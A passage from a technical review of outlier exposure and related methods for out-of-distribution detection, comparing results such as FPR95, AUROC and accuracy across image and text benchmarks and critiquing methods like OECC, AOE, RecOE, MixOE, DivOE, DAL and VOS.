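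The Tiny ImageNet result may partly reflect how the images were prepared. FPR95 fell to 0.4% on house numbers and on two collections of scenes, but only to 11.6% on other ImageNet classes, which the researchers cropped around the object as in Tiny ImageNet. Those classes are also the most similar to Tiny ImageNet in content, so their higher FPR95 could be due to the cropping, the content, or both. Random noise remained difficult to detect, with an FPR95 of 45.4% for one type and 49.0% for another.

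A different score recovered some of these losses. It replaces the top probability with the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, which the training loss also uses, and low values mark outliers. This score depends on every class, including those with tiny probabilities. Average FPR95 fell from 14.0% to 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet and from 28.2% to 19.6% on scenes, but only from 9.5% to 9.0% on CIFAR-10, which has far fewer classes.

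In a newer replication, reported in *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found less consistent gains. They trained networks with and without exposure and tested them on the *OpenOOD v1.5* outliers. Their FPR95 measures missed outliers instead. With CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data, exposure lowered FPR95 from 48.17% to 19.84% on near outliers. However, half of the near-outlier datasets consist of Tiny ImageNet pictures, and the proxy outliers came from the same source, though from different classes.

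On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, outlier exposure barely changed FPR95 on far outliers (35.18%, compared with 35.43% without it) and lowered AUROC from 90.13% to 88.21%. LogitNorm, which uses no outliers, reached an FPR95 of 25.31% on the same test.

### Results on text

For text, Hendrycks and colleagues trained small recurrent networks for five epochs and fine-tuned them for two, with Wikipedia sentences as proxy outliers. The test outliers included restaurant reviews, emails and image captions. The error rate here is FPR90, the share of in-distribution texts flagged when the detector catches 90% of outliers.

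| In-distribution text | FPR90 before | FPR90 after |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts, sorted by topic | 42.4% | 4.9% |
| Questions, sorted by type | 43.5% | 0.8% |
| Movie reviews, positive or negative | 74.9% | 27.3% |

The researchers had to process the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the in-distribution text. Without this step, the network could use trivial cues to tell the two apart and was much worse at detecting other outliers.

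They also applied outlier exposure to language models, which predict the next word or character, by adding a loss term that favors uniform predictions on the Wikipedia text. FPR90 fell from 48.5% to 1.0% for a word-level model. For a character-level model it fell only from 99.0% to 89.4%, a false alarm rate still too high for practical use, although AUROC rose from 77.5% to 86.3%.

### Confidence as a probability of being right

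A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80% of its predictions made with 80% confidence should be correct. Temperature scaling, the usual correction, divides the logits by a constant chosen on held-out in-distribution data. It cannot correct for outliers, which are absent from those data.

Hendrycks and colleagues measured calibration on equal numbers of in-distribution images and outliers, counting every prediction on an outlier as wrong. A CIFAR-10 classifier with 95% accuracy is therefore right on only 47.5% of the combined images. They calculated calibration error as the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy.

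| In-distribution data | Temperature scaling only | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 22.3% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.7% | 8.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12.0% | 6.9% |

Part of the remaining error is unavoidable with ten softmax outputs, because the top probability cannot fall below 10% even when the prediction is certain to be wrong. Rescaling the top probability *p* to (*p* − 1/*K*)/(1 − 1/*K*) gives a uniform prediction a confidence of zero and changes the bicycle's from 0.28 to 0.20. This lowered the CIFAR-10 error from 9.3% to 6.7%.

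These figures mainly reflect lower confidence on outliers and do not show that calibration improved on CIFAR-10 alone. The benefit would be much smaller in a photo app where one upload in a hundred is an outlier than in this test, where half the inputs are outliers.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Training for uncertainty could interfere with classification. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared several methods using OpenImages, a large photograph collection, as the proxy dataset.

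| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 95.16% | 77.16% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 94.13% | 73.47% |
| Outlier exposure | 95.06% | 77.19% |
| Background class | 95.21% | 77.61% |
| Separate yes-or-no output | 95.28% | 77.35% |

Only energy training clearly lowered accuracy. But Bitterwolf and colleagues fine-tuned the plain classifier for ten epochs for energy training and used a different schedule for the other methods, so the loss function may not be the only cause. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned for ten epochs with each method, energy training and outlier exposure both gave 94.51% accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly below the original 94.84%. On ImageNet, energy training gave lower accuracy than outlier exposure, 74.19% against 75.90%.

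Outlier exposure itself can slightly raise or lower classification accuracy. In the 2018 experiments, training from scratch with outliers reduced the classification error by 0.9 points. Wan and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and by 0.6 on the ImageNet subset. These experiments used different proxy data and networks, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear.

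### The cost under covariate shift

Li and colleagues tested how well classifiers recognise familiar classes in images that differ from their training images, which accuracy on CIFAR-10's own test set does not measure. They trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, one of them with outlier exposure, using λ = 0.5 and small photographs from 597 ImageNet classes as proxy outliers. They then measured accuracy on STL-10 and CINIC-10, two other photograph collections with the same classes, and on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog.

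Exposure lowered accuracy on these shifted images by more than 10 points. It improved detection on most sets of semantic outliers but not on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Li and colleagues suggest that the features separating CIFAR-10 from other natural photographs do not help detect digits, because digits look so different. That cannot be the whole explanation, since pixel noise also looks unlike natural photographs, and in experiments from 2018, exposure lowered FPR95 on one kind of pixel noise from 47.6% to 0.5%.

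They attribute the loss of accuracy to the training objective, which rewards high uncertainty over a large and varied set of inputs. A blurred truck differs from the trucks in CIFAR-10 and may share features with the proxy outliers, so the network gives it an uncertain prediction too. This explanation is incomplete, because uncertainty alone does not make a prediction wrong. If the probability of "truck" falls from 90% to 15% but remains the highest of the ten classes, the prediction is still correct. Accuracy falls only if training on the outliers also suppresses the evidence that puts "truck" first.

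The choice of datasets may have made the effect larger. STL-10 consists of ImageNet photographs, and CINIC-10 adds shrunken ImageNet photographs to CIFAR-10. The proxy outliers were also ImageNet photographs, so the network may have learned to associate the look of these images with outliers. That would not explain the loss on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, which do not come from ImageNet.

The experiment shows that exposure can do serious harm under covariate shift, but not that it always does. It covers one network type, one in-distribution dataset and one proxy collection, with three runs per method. Both networks were trained from scratch, so the result may not apply to a brief fine-tuning at a low learning rate. The experiment also measures accuracy on all shifted images, including those the detector would pass to a person. A builder can run the same check by applying blur and noise to held-out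 photographs and measuring accuracy before and after exposure, both overall and on the images the detector accepts.

### Controlling confidence on both datasets

Some later methods keep the two datasets but change what the network learns from them. Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, or OECC, replaced the cross-entropy on outliers and added a term for in-distribution confidence:

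$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\lambda_1\big(A_{\text{tr}}-\bar c\big)^2+\lambda_2\sum_{x'}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big|\frac1K-p_k(x')\Big|$$

*L<sub>CE</sub>* is the classification loss, *A<sub>tr</sub>* is the classifier's training accuracy, and *c̄* is its average top probability on in-distribution data. If the accuracy is 95% and the average confidence has fallen to 85%, the middle term is λ<sub>1</sub> × 0.01, and training pushes the confidence back up. If the confidence is higher than the accuracy, training pushes it down.

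The last term is proportional to the total variation distance between the prediction and the uniform distribution. For three classes with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the absolute differences from 1/3 sum to 0.27 + 0.03 + 0.23 = 0.53. The term acts on all classes at once. An earlier version penalised only the highest probability, but pushing it down could make another class the highest, and the network never converged to a uniform prediction.

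Training has two stages because an untrained network has low accuracy and the confidence term would slow its learning. The builder first trains an ordinary classifier, records its accuracy, and then fine-tunes it with the full loss. Papadopoulos and colleagues report better detection than standard outlier exposure on both images and text. The design has a weakness when training accuracy is close to 100% but test accuracy is much lower, because the confidence term then encourages the overconfidence it should prevent.

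### Softer labels for outliers

Wan and colleagues object to the uniform target because it discards an outlier's resemblance to particular classes. If the classes are cat, dog and truck, the target for a school bus is one third for each, although a school bus resembles a truck much more than a cat. Their method, adaptive confidence outlier exposure (AOE), instead uses a softened copy of the network's own prediction as the target, computed by dividing the outlier's logits by a temperature *T* before applying the softmax.

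Suppose the network gives the school bus logits of 4 for truck, 1 for dog and 0 for cat.

| Target | Truck | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| *T* = 1 (the prediction itself) | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| *T* = 4 | 54.3% | 25.7% | 20.0% |
| *T* = 10 | 41.5% | 30.7% | 27.8% |
| Uniform | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The network learns the temperature *T* during training, within a range of 1 to 10. One loss term brings the softened target closer to uniform, which favours a high temperature. Another brings the prediction closer to the target. In the joint version of AOE, both terms update the temperature and the network's weights together. The alternating version updates the temperature using only the first term, so only the small step size and the limit of 10 stop it from rising.

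The tests used *OpenOOD v1.5* and a ResNet-18. The table gives FPR95 for the joint version, as the share of outliers accepted.

| In-distribution data | Outliers | Outlier exposure | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 19.84% | 17.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 13.13% | 10.62% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 30.73% | 30.09% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 54.82% | 46.12% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Near | 52.55% | 50.83% |
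| ImageNet, 200 classes | Far | 35.18% | 33.08% |

Most gains were about two points, but one on CIFAR-100 was much larger. Accuracy was also 0.1 to 0.7 points higher than with standard exposure. A fixed temperature of 4.5 achieved a good part of the improvement on CIFAR-10, with 18.70% on near outliers and 11.35% on far ones. Its 46.30% on far outliers for CIFAR-100 nearly matched AOE, but its results varied much more between runs.

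The theoretical argument for AOE is weaker than the experimental evidence. Wan and colleagues derive an upper limit on the gap between the average scores of in-distribution data and outliers, and argue that uniform targets lower this limit, but lowering an upper limit does not prove that the gap itself shrinks. AOE's targets also differ less from uniform targets than they seem to, because a target with *T* above 1 is always flatter than the prediction it came from. If the network could match its targets perfectly, repeated updates would still lead to a uniform prediction, only more gradually.

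### Learning from features instead of probabilities

The RecOE method of Shen and colleagues leaves the class probabilities of outliers alone and trains the features. It learns two subspaces, each a small set of directions in feature space. One should capture how in-distribution features vary, and the other how proxy outliers vary. The method scales each feature vector to length 1, subtracts the average for the relevant dataset, and measures how much of the vector *ẑ* the subspace fails to reconstruct:

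$$E_j(x)=\big\lVert \hat z_j-U_jU_j^{\top}\hat z_j\big\rVert^2$$

The columns of *U<sub>j</sub>* are the directions of subspace *j*. The score is the outlier subspace's error minus the in-distribution subspace's error, and low values mark outliers. Suppose the feature space is two-dimensional, the in-distribution subspace is the horizontal axis, the outlier subspace is the vertical axis, and both averages are zero. A truck with features (0.8, 0.6) has an error of 0.36 in the in-distribution subspace and 0.64 in the outlier subspace, so its score is 0.28. A bicycle at (0.6, −0.8) has the errors reversed and scores −0.28.

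Training adds three terms to the classification loss. The first reduces each dataset's error in its own subspace, the second penalises errors below a set margin in the other dataset's subspace, and the third, which is small, penalises directions shared by the two subspaces. On CIFAR-10, removing the second term raised FPR95 from 4.36% to 29.19%, while removing the third raised it only to 4.77%.

When both methods fine-tuned the same classifiers, RecOE had an average FPR95 of 4.36% on CIFAR-10 and 36.32% on ImageNet, compared with 13.76% and 61.94% for standard outlier exposure. Each RecOE epoch on CIFAR-10 took 18.4% longer. The two methods had similar classification accuracy on both datasets. On ImageNet, both raised accuracy to about 76% from the original classifier's 68.72%. The original classifier was therefore undertrained, which hides any accuracy lost to outlier exposure and puts detectors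 that use the original network at a disadvantage.

The advantage was less clear when the in-distribution data and proxy outliers both came from ImageNet, with 100 classes in one group and 800 in the other. RecOE accepted fewer outliers at the usual threshold, reducing FPR95 from 69.17% to 63.57%, but it ranked random pairs of images correctly less often, reducing AUROC from 85.78% to 80.78%.

Shen and colleagues also tested a version of RecOE that freezes the classifier and learns only the two subspaces. On ImageNet, it had an FPR95 of 46.78%, compared with 48.60% for the best detector without outliers. Each epoch took about a tenth as long as in full RecOE training. The gain from the outliers is small in this case, but the classifier's predictions stay unchanged.

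## Choosing, extending or generating the outliers

Outlier exposure is useful only if the features a network learns from example outliers also help it detect kinds of outliers that are missing from those examples. Whether they do depends on the collection of examples at least as much as on the loss. Developers can choose a better collection, alter its images, or generate outliers from the in-distribution data.

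### Diversity and size

Hendrycks and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with outliers from some of CIFAR-100's classes. The average AUPR was 78.5% with ten outlier classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and adding more classes barely helped. In their main experiment, AUPR was 59.2% without outliers and 90.5% with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images.

This test cannot fully separate diversity from size. Each CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, so unless the researchers held the total fixed, ten classes supplied 5,000 outliers and 50 classes supplied 25,000. Two of their other results are better evidence about diversity. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved with outliers from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images but only ten kinds of object. Using 50,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web pictures covering thousands of kinds of object, worked nearly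 as well as using their usual sample of about 1% of that collection, or roughly 800,000 images.

Web photographs helped a handwritten-digit classifier as well as the house-number classifier, raising the digit classifier's AUPR from 94.2% to 97.0%. For movie reviews, replacing Wikipedia with books from Project Gutenberg raised AUROC only from 89.3% to 90.1%.

### Easy cues that separate the datasets

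The easiest way to make outliers is to add random noise to the training photographs. When Hendrycks and colleagues tried this, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before.

This follows from the loss. Suppose some cue, such as grain, is present in every training outlier and absent from every CIFAR-10 photograph. A network can then predict 10% for every class when the cue is present, and predict as before when it is absent. This minimizes the outlier loss without changing the classification loss, so learning anything else about the outliers would not lower the training loss further.

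At test time, this rule helps only with outliers that have the cue. If the original detector accepted 60% of test outliers, and one in ten test outliers has the cue regardless of their content, the new detector still accepts 54%. This failure can't be detected from the training loss, which is as low as it would be if the network had learned what frogs look like.

Real datasets also contain such cues. Two image collections may differ in compression, borders or how the pictures were shrunk, and two text collections may differ in capital letters or the spacing around punctuation. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore had to make their Wikipedia sentences look more like the in-distribution text. These differences were less of a problem in their main image experiment, because the CIFAR photographs and the outliers both came from 80 Million Tiny Images and so went through the same collection process.

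The developer can apply the same cropping, resizing and compression to both datasets, then train a small classifier to tell them apart using only tiny patches or colour averages. If it succeeds almost perfectly, the large network can probably also separate them without recognising any objects. Validation outliers from a third source provide another check, because they are unlikely to share the low-level cue that distinguishes the training outliers.

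### How few outliers are enough

A few hundred outliers can be enough when the in-distribution data are narrow. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) studies anomaly detection, where the detector has to recognise one kind of ordinary data without class labels. In the paper's main benchmark, one class, such as ships, is ordinary and the dataset's other classes are the test anomalies. The training outliers come from a separate web collection.

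They compared two ways of learning from the outliers. One is a standard binary classifier, which divides the feature space with a flat boundary. Everything on one side counts as ordinary, however far it is from the training data. The other, called hypersphere classification, pulls ordinary images towards a central point. If φ(*x*) is the network's feature vector measured from that point, the losses are

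$$\ell_{\text{ordinary}}(x)=\lVert\varphi(x)\rVert^2,\qquad \ell_{\text{outlier}}(x)=-\log\left(1-e^{-\lVert\varphi(x)\rVert^2}\right)$$

An outlier at a squared distance of 0.1 from the centre has a loss of 2.35, and moving it to a squared distance of 3 reduces the loss to 0.05. The ordinary region is a ball, so the detector also flags images that are far from the centre in directions where there were no training outliers.

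With all the available outliers, the methods performed about equally. On 30 ImageNet classes, average AUROC was 97.7% for the binary classifier, 97.3% for hypersphere classification and 91.6% for the best earlier method trained from scratch. About 256 random outliers were enough for the binary classifier to beat that earlier method. Hypersphere classification beat the binary classifier only with very few outliers, up to about 8 on CIFAR-10 and 32 on ImageNet.

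Liznerski and colleagues then reduced the outlier set to one image. For each ordinary class, they used an evolutionary algorithm to search for the outlier that gave the best test AUROC and the one that gave the worst.

| Single training outlier | CIFAR-10, binary classifier | CIFAR-10, hypersphere | Ten ImageNet classes, binary classifier | Ten ImageNet classes, hypersphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
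| Best found | 69.9% | 77.7% | 75.5% | 79.3% |
| Worst found | 31.6% | 43.3% | 26.3% | 39.2% |

The 79.3% figure shows how much information one image can carry, but nobody could reach it in practice because the search used the test anomalies to choose the image. Someone who picks one outlier without such a search could end up near the bottom row, where the detector is worse than chance. According to Liznerski and colleagues, one optimal outlier helps about as much as 32 random ones, so collecting 32 random ones is easier.

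The worst images often had similar colours to the ordinary class. This conflicts with the common advice to train on outliers close to the in-distribution data. With only one outlier, the network may learn to treat the shared colours as signs of an outlier, while a larger set would also contain outliers with other colours.

These results depend on the ordinary data being narrow. When Liznerski and colleagues treated all but one class as ordinary and tested on the remaining class, both methods needed many more outliers. That setting is closer to that of a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has ten known classes but also learns from labels.

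Pretrained features reduce the need for outliers further. Given only the name of the ordinary class and the phrase "a photo of something", CLIP had an average AUROC of 98.5% on CIFAR-10 with no training images. Fine-tuning with outliers raised this to 99.6%. But on handwritten digits, fine-tuning raised CLIP's AUROC from only 59.0% to 96.0%.

### Adding outliers to a text detector

Hofmann and colleagues measured the same transition on text. AP-OOD, their detector for language models, can train on ordinary text alone or use the hypersphere loss above, with its distance replacing ‖φ(*x*)‖². The language model stays frozen. They trained the detector on 100,000 articles from the news summarisation task and between 0 and 10,000 proxy texts from C4, a large web collection.

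Adding proxy texts raised AUROC. Using all 10,000 cut the average FPR95 from 4.67% to 0.11% on the input texts and from 16.26% to 0.73% on the generated summaries. On the easiest outliers, discussion posts and chats, AP-OOD and two other detectors were almost perfect with as few as eight proxy texts. Another method, which compares two Mahalanobis distances, needed at least 1,024 because it has to estimate and invert a covariance matrix for the outliers.

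Hofmann and colleagues used a held-out part of C4 to choose AP-OOD's settings even when they trained it with zero outliers. That result therefore still depends on some outlier information, and the improvement from 4.67% to 0.11% measures only what training on the outliers adds.

In English–French translation, proxy outliers improved results on average but made some worse. The proxies were 100,000 examples from ParaCrawl, a collection of translated web pages.

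| Test outliers, input texts | FPR95 without training outliers | FPR95 with 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Koran | 91.07% | 11.63% |
| Film subtitles | 66.35% | 29.25% |
| News from 2014 | 95.10% | 63.15% |
| Medical texts | 61.55% | 79.79% |
| Legal texts | 89.19% | 95.91% |
| Average over eight sets | 75.25% | 49.40% |

One possible explanation is that the translation model's training data include parliamentary and United Nations documents. Training against web pages may lead the detector to treat formal, technical language as in-distribution, so it would miss legal and medical texts. An average over test sets can hide this kind of failure, and the builder would find it only by testing on the outliers that matter in the application.

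### Mining and mixing

Most images in a large proxy collection become uninformative early in training because the network soon gives them nearly uniform predictions. Outlier mining focuses on the rest by repeatedly scoring a large pool of candidates with the current network and training on those that look most like in-distribution data.

Hendrycks and colleagues tried a version that gives difficult outliers more weight. This improved detection of the hardest test outliers but made detection of noise slightly worse. Difficult outliers are nearly all sharp, natural photographs, so training on them provides few examples of unnatural textures.

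MixOE (Mixup Outlier Exposure) blends training images with outlier images. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) designed it in *Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection with Mixup Outlier Exposure* after finding that ordinary outlier exposure fails on closely related classes. They trained classifiers on about 100 classes of birds, dogs, flowers, cars or aircraft and held out the remaining classes as near outliers. For the bird classifier, ordinary outlier exposure raised AUPR from 94.3% to 99.2% when the test outliers were photographs of scenes, but AUPR fell from 67.6% to 67.3% when they were unseen bird species. On four of the five datasets, none of the seven alternatives they tested beat the plain softmax score at detecting held-out classes.

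The researchers ranked the classes by how accurately and confidently a classifier recognised them, kept the best as in-distribution data, and held out the rest. This was meant to keep poor classification accuracy from distorting the detection results. They avoided random splits because detection results varied widely with the choice of classes.

They then blended dog photographs with scenes pixel by pixel. Even when a scene made up 30% of the image, both the plain network and the one with outlier exposure often predicted a breed with almost 100% confidence. Outlier exposure had trained the network's response to dogs and to scenes, but not how quickly its confidence should fall for blends of the two.

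MixOE trains on the blends directly. For an in-distribution image *x* with label *y*, a proxy outlier *x′* and a random mixing weight λ, it uses

$$\tilde x=\lambda x+(1-\lambda)x',\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{U}$$

where *U* is the uniform distribution over the classes. For a blend of 70% frog and 30% bicycle in CIFAR-10, the target is 0.7 + 0.3/10 = 73% for "frog" and 3% for each other class. The full loss can also include pure in-distribution images, pure outliers, and blends of two in-distribution images. Zhang and colleagues report that MixOE consistently improved detection on their five datasets. The method assumes that a blend of two photographs is a useful model of a near outlier. An unfamiliar bird species doesn't look like a bird with a faint street scene over it, so the benefit probably comes from controlling confidence around the training data in general.

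### Extrapolating from real outliers

DivOE keeps the object in a proxy outlier and changes its pixels. It is the method of Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of in-distribution images and a batch of proxy outliers.
2. Choose a fraction of the outliers, for example half.
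3. Change every pixel of the chosen outliers by a small amount in the direction that increases the outlier loss, and repeat this several times.
4. After each change, limit the total difference from the original image to at most ε per pixel.
5. Train on the in-distribution images, the unchanged outliers and the altered outliers together.

Step 3 uses the update

$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{(t)}+a\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell_{\text{OE}}(x^{(t)})\big)\right)$$

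where *a* is the step size and Π<sub>ε</sub> applies the limit in step 4. Suppose earlier training has lowered the "frog" probability of a bicycle from 82% to 28%. The update looks for a nearby version of the picture that the network still calls a frog with high confidence, and training then removes that confidence too. Because the search starts from a bicycle and moves only a limited distance, the result should still show a bicycle.

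Zhu and colleagues compared several methods by fine-tuning the same classifiers. NTOM and POEM are mining methods. NTOM greedily picks informative outliers, while POEM uses Thompson sampling, which balances trying uncertain choices against repeating ones that worked. The CIFAR experiments used Tiny ImageNet as the proxy collection and five sets of textures and scenes as test outliers. The table gives average FPR95.

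| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 13.76% | 27.67% | 61.94% |
| Energy training | 18.15% | 27.86% | 66.94% |
| NTOM | 17.76% | 27.58% | 66.32% |
| POEM | 17.81% | 26.50% | 67.81% |
| MixOE | 13.57% | 35.26% | 70.12% |
| DivOE | 11.66% | 24.80% | 60.12% |

DivOE has the lowest error in every column, but its lead over plain outlier exposure is only two to three points. Mining made little difference compared with energy training. MixOE did worse than plain exposure on two of the three datasets, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to its design for closely related classes. The test sets contain few near outliers, so this comparison doesn't measure what MixOE is meant to improve.

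More extrapolation does not always improve detection. Altering the whole batch of outliers could make detection worse than altering none, and a large ε brought the results back towards those of plain exposure. The altered images are useful alongside a broad range of ordinary outliers but can't replace them, which fits the 2018 finding on hard outliers.

### Training against the worst nearby distribution

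None of these methods explicitly relates the proxy outliers to the unknown test outliers. *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) derives an error bound that relates the two and uses it to design a method called DAL.

The bound depends on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far, on average, we would have to move the points of one distribution to turn it into another. If proxy outliers follow N(4, 1) and test outliers follow N(−4, 1), every point has to move 8 units, so the distance is 8.

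Suppose the outlier loss changes by at most *L* per unit of distance. Pair each test outlier with a proxy outlier. The loss on the test outlier is at most the loss on its partner plus *L* times the distance between them. Averaging over the pairs and choosing the cheapest pairing gives

$$R_O(w)\le R_A(w)+L\,W(D_O,D_A)$$

where *R<sub>O</sub>* and *R<sub>A</sub>* are a network's average losses on test and proxy outliers, *w* stands for its weights, and *W(D<sub>O</sub>, D<sub>A</sub>)* is the distance between the two distributions. Adding the classification loss *R<sub>I</sub>* and the error from finite samples gives the full bound. With high probability, a network trained by outlier exposure satisfies

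$$R_I(\hat w)+\alpha R_O(\hat w)\le\min_w\big[R_I(w)+\alpha R_A(w)\big]+\alpha L\,W(D_O,D_A)+O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)+O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt m}\right)$$

Here *ŵ* are the trained weights, α is the weight on the outlier loss, and *n* and *m* are the numbers of in-distribution images and proxy outliers. More data shrinks the last two terms but not the Wasserstein term, which is 0.4 when α = 0.5, *L* = 0.1 and the distance is 8.

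DAL tries to reduce the effect of this term by training against every distribution within a distance ρ of the proxy outliers:

$$\min_w\Big[R_I(w)+\alpha\sup_{W(D',D_A)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D'}\,\ell_{\text{OE}}(x)\Big]$$

If the test outliers are 8 units away and ρ is 2, the nearest distribution in this set is at most 6 units away. Searching over distributions directly is impossible, but a known duality theorem turns the problem into a search over individual points, with a price γ for each unit of movement. In each training step, DAL performs these operations:

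1. Compute feature vectors for a batch of proxy outliers and add a small random displacement to each.
2. Adjust the displacements by gradient steps to increase the outlier loss minus γ times the size of the displacement.
3. Raise γ if the average displacement exceeds ρ, and lower it if the average is below ρ.
4. Update the network on the in-distribution images and the displaced outliers.

DivOE limits how far each image can move, while DAL limits only the average distance, so DAL can move a few outliers a long way and leave the others almost where they were. Wang and colleagues report that DAL lowered average FPR95 by 1.99 to 13.46 points on CIFAR benchmarks compared with ordinary outlier exposure.

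The theory assumes independent samples, bounded losses, a proper distance between inputs, and a loss whose rate of change is at most *L*. Cross-entropy is unbounded when probabilities can approach zero, so the theorem covers it only if the network's outputs are limited in some way. The theorem also assumes that the space and its distances are fixed, but DAL searches among feature vectors, whose positions change as the network trains.

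Even when the assumptions hold, a builder can't calculate the bound without a sample of test outliers, and the bound limits the training loss rather than FPR95. A large distance between the training and test outliers weakens the guarantee but doesn't imply poor detection. For example, web photographs are very far from emojis, but training on them helped the house-number classifier detect emojis. The builder also can't just choose a large ρ, because a wide enough set of distributions would include trucks and frogs, which are among the network's own classes, and the network would have to be uncertain about them.

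### Generating outliers without a proxy collection

Generators could supply near outliers without anyone having to collect them. In 2018 Lee and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) alongside a classifier. The GAN learned to produce images close to the boundary of the in-distribution data, and the classifier learned to make uncertain predictions on them. Hendrycks and colleagues ran the public code for this method with its default settings, then fine-tuned the same network with real outliers. They used FPR95 to measure false alarms.

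| Training | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 32.3% | 88.1% | 66.6% | 67.2% |
| With GAN outliers | 37.3% | 89.6% | 66.2% | 69.3% |
| GAN outliers, then real ones | 11.8% | 97.2% | 49.0% | 77.9% |

GAN outliers slightly improved the overall ranking on CIFAR-10 but raised the false-alarm rate at the strict threshold. The comparison left out the tuning on each test distribution that Lee and colleagues had used, so it shows how GAN outliers work when the builder doesn't know the test outliers.

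Later methods often generate feature vectors, which are much easier to produce than images. The best known is VOS, or virtual outlier synthesis, which Du and colleagues proposed in 2022:

1. Train the classifier until its features are reasonably stable.
2. Calculate the mean feature vector of each class and a shared covariance matrix.
3. Draw many random vectors from each class's Gaussian distribution.
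4. Keep only the vectors with the lowest likelihood.
5. Train the network to give these vectors a higher energy than real feature vectors, while it continues to learn the classes.

With a single feature, the least likely of 10,000 draws typically lies almost four standard deviations from the mean. With 512 independent features, a typical draw is about 22.6 standard deviations from the mean, and the least likely of 10,000 is at about 25, only 12% farther out. The synthetic outliers therefore form a thin shell around each class, in random directions. Real outliers may lie in a few particular directions, or inside the shell if the network's features fail to distinguish them from the class.

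VOS also can't train the early layers on outliers, because its synthetic vectors enter the network near the end. In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, VOS had an FPR95 of 34.30% on CIFAR-10, compared with 32.82% for the energy score on a classifier trained without outliers. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 70.87% and 71.93%. Zhu and colleagues used every outlier method only for fine-tuning, which may put VOS at a disadvantage, since Du and colleagues designed it for the main training.

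NPOS, a 2023 method by Tao and colleagues, drops the Gaussian assumption. It scales feature vectors to length 1 and finds the training examples whose *k*-th nearest neighbour is farthest away. These examples should lie on the edge of the data. NPOS then draws random points around them and keeps those farthest from the training data. This works for classes with irregular shapes, but rare in-distribution examples also have distant neighbours. If CIFAR-10 contained only a few pictures of tree frogs, NPOS could place outliers beside them.

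Dream-OOD, also from 2023, turns synthetic vectors into images. Du and colleagues first train an image encoder so that the features of each class align with a text model's representation of the class name. They sample unlikely vectors around the classes and give them to a diffusion model that generates images from text representations. The classifier then trains on these images as outliers. Unlike the vectors in VOS, the images pass through every layer of the network. However, the diffusion model has learned from an enormous collection of web images and captions, so Dream-OOD's outliers, like those in a proxy collection, contain information from beyond the in-distribution data.

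A 2025 method called HamOS explores the feature space with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling technique borrowed from physics. Independent random draws tend to stay close to where they started. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo instead treats a sample as a ball rolling over a landscape whose low points are the desirable places. If *z* is the position, *v* a random starting velocity and *p̂(z)* an estimate of how desirable a position is, the total energy is

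$$H(z,v)=-\log\hat p(z)+\tfrac12\lVert v\rVert^2$$

The sampler follows the ball for several small steps and then accepts the new position with probability min(1, *e*<sup>*H*<sub>old</sub> − *H*<sub>new</sub></sup>). Exact motion would keep *H* constant, and the small steps approximate it closely, so the sampler rejects few moves, even long ones. HamOS bases *p̂* on distances to the nearest training examples. It moves samples through the space between classes and discards any that come too close to the in-distribution data. This produces more varied outliers than the thin shell in VOS, but the features still come from a network that has learned only the known classes.

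Adversarial synthesis searches directly for inputs the network gets wrong instead of sampling outliers at random. Hein and colleagues did this by looking for the most misleading variations of noise images. A builder can also start from an in-distribution photograph and change it until the evidence for its class disappears. If the change is too small, a photograph of a frog still shows a frog, and labelling it an outlier makes the classifier less reliable on imperfect photographs. A large change leaves a visible pattern that the network can memorise, as it did with added noise.

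### Finding a usable collection

Large web collections also contain images of the known classes. Removing the exact CIFAR images from 80 Million Tiny Images still left other pictures of frogs and trucks. Using these pictures as outliers trains the network to be uncertain about objects it should recognise.

The expected effect is easy to estimate. Frogs make up 10% of CIFAR-10. If they also make up 1% of the proxy outliers, the batches are equally large, and the outlier loss has a weight of 0.5, then the uniform target accounts for

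$$\frac{0.5\times0.01}{0.10+0.5\times0.01}=4.8\%$$

of the total weight on frogs. An ideal network's confidence in a clear frog falls from 100% to about 96%. If frogs make up 10% of the proxy outliers, it falls to 70%.

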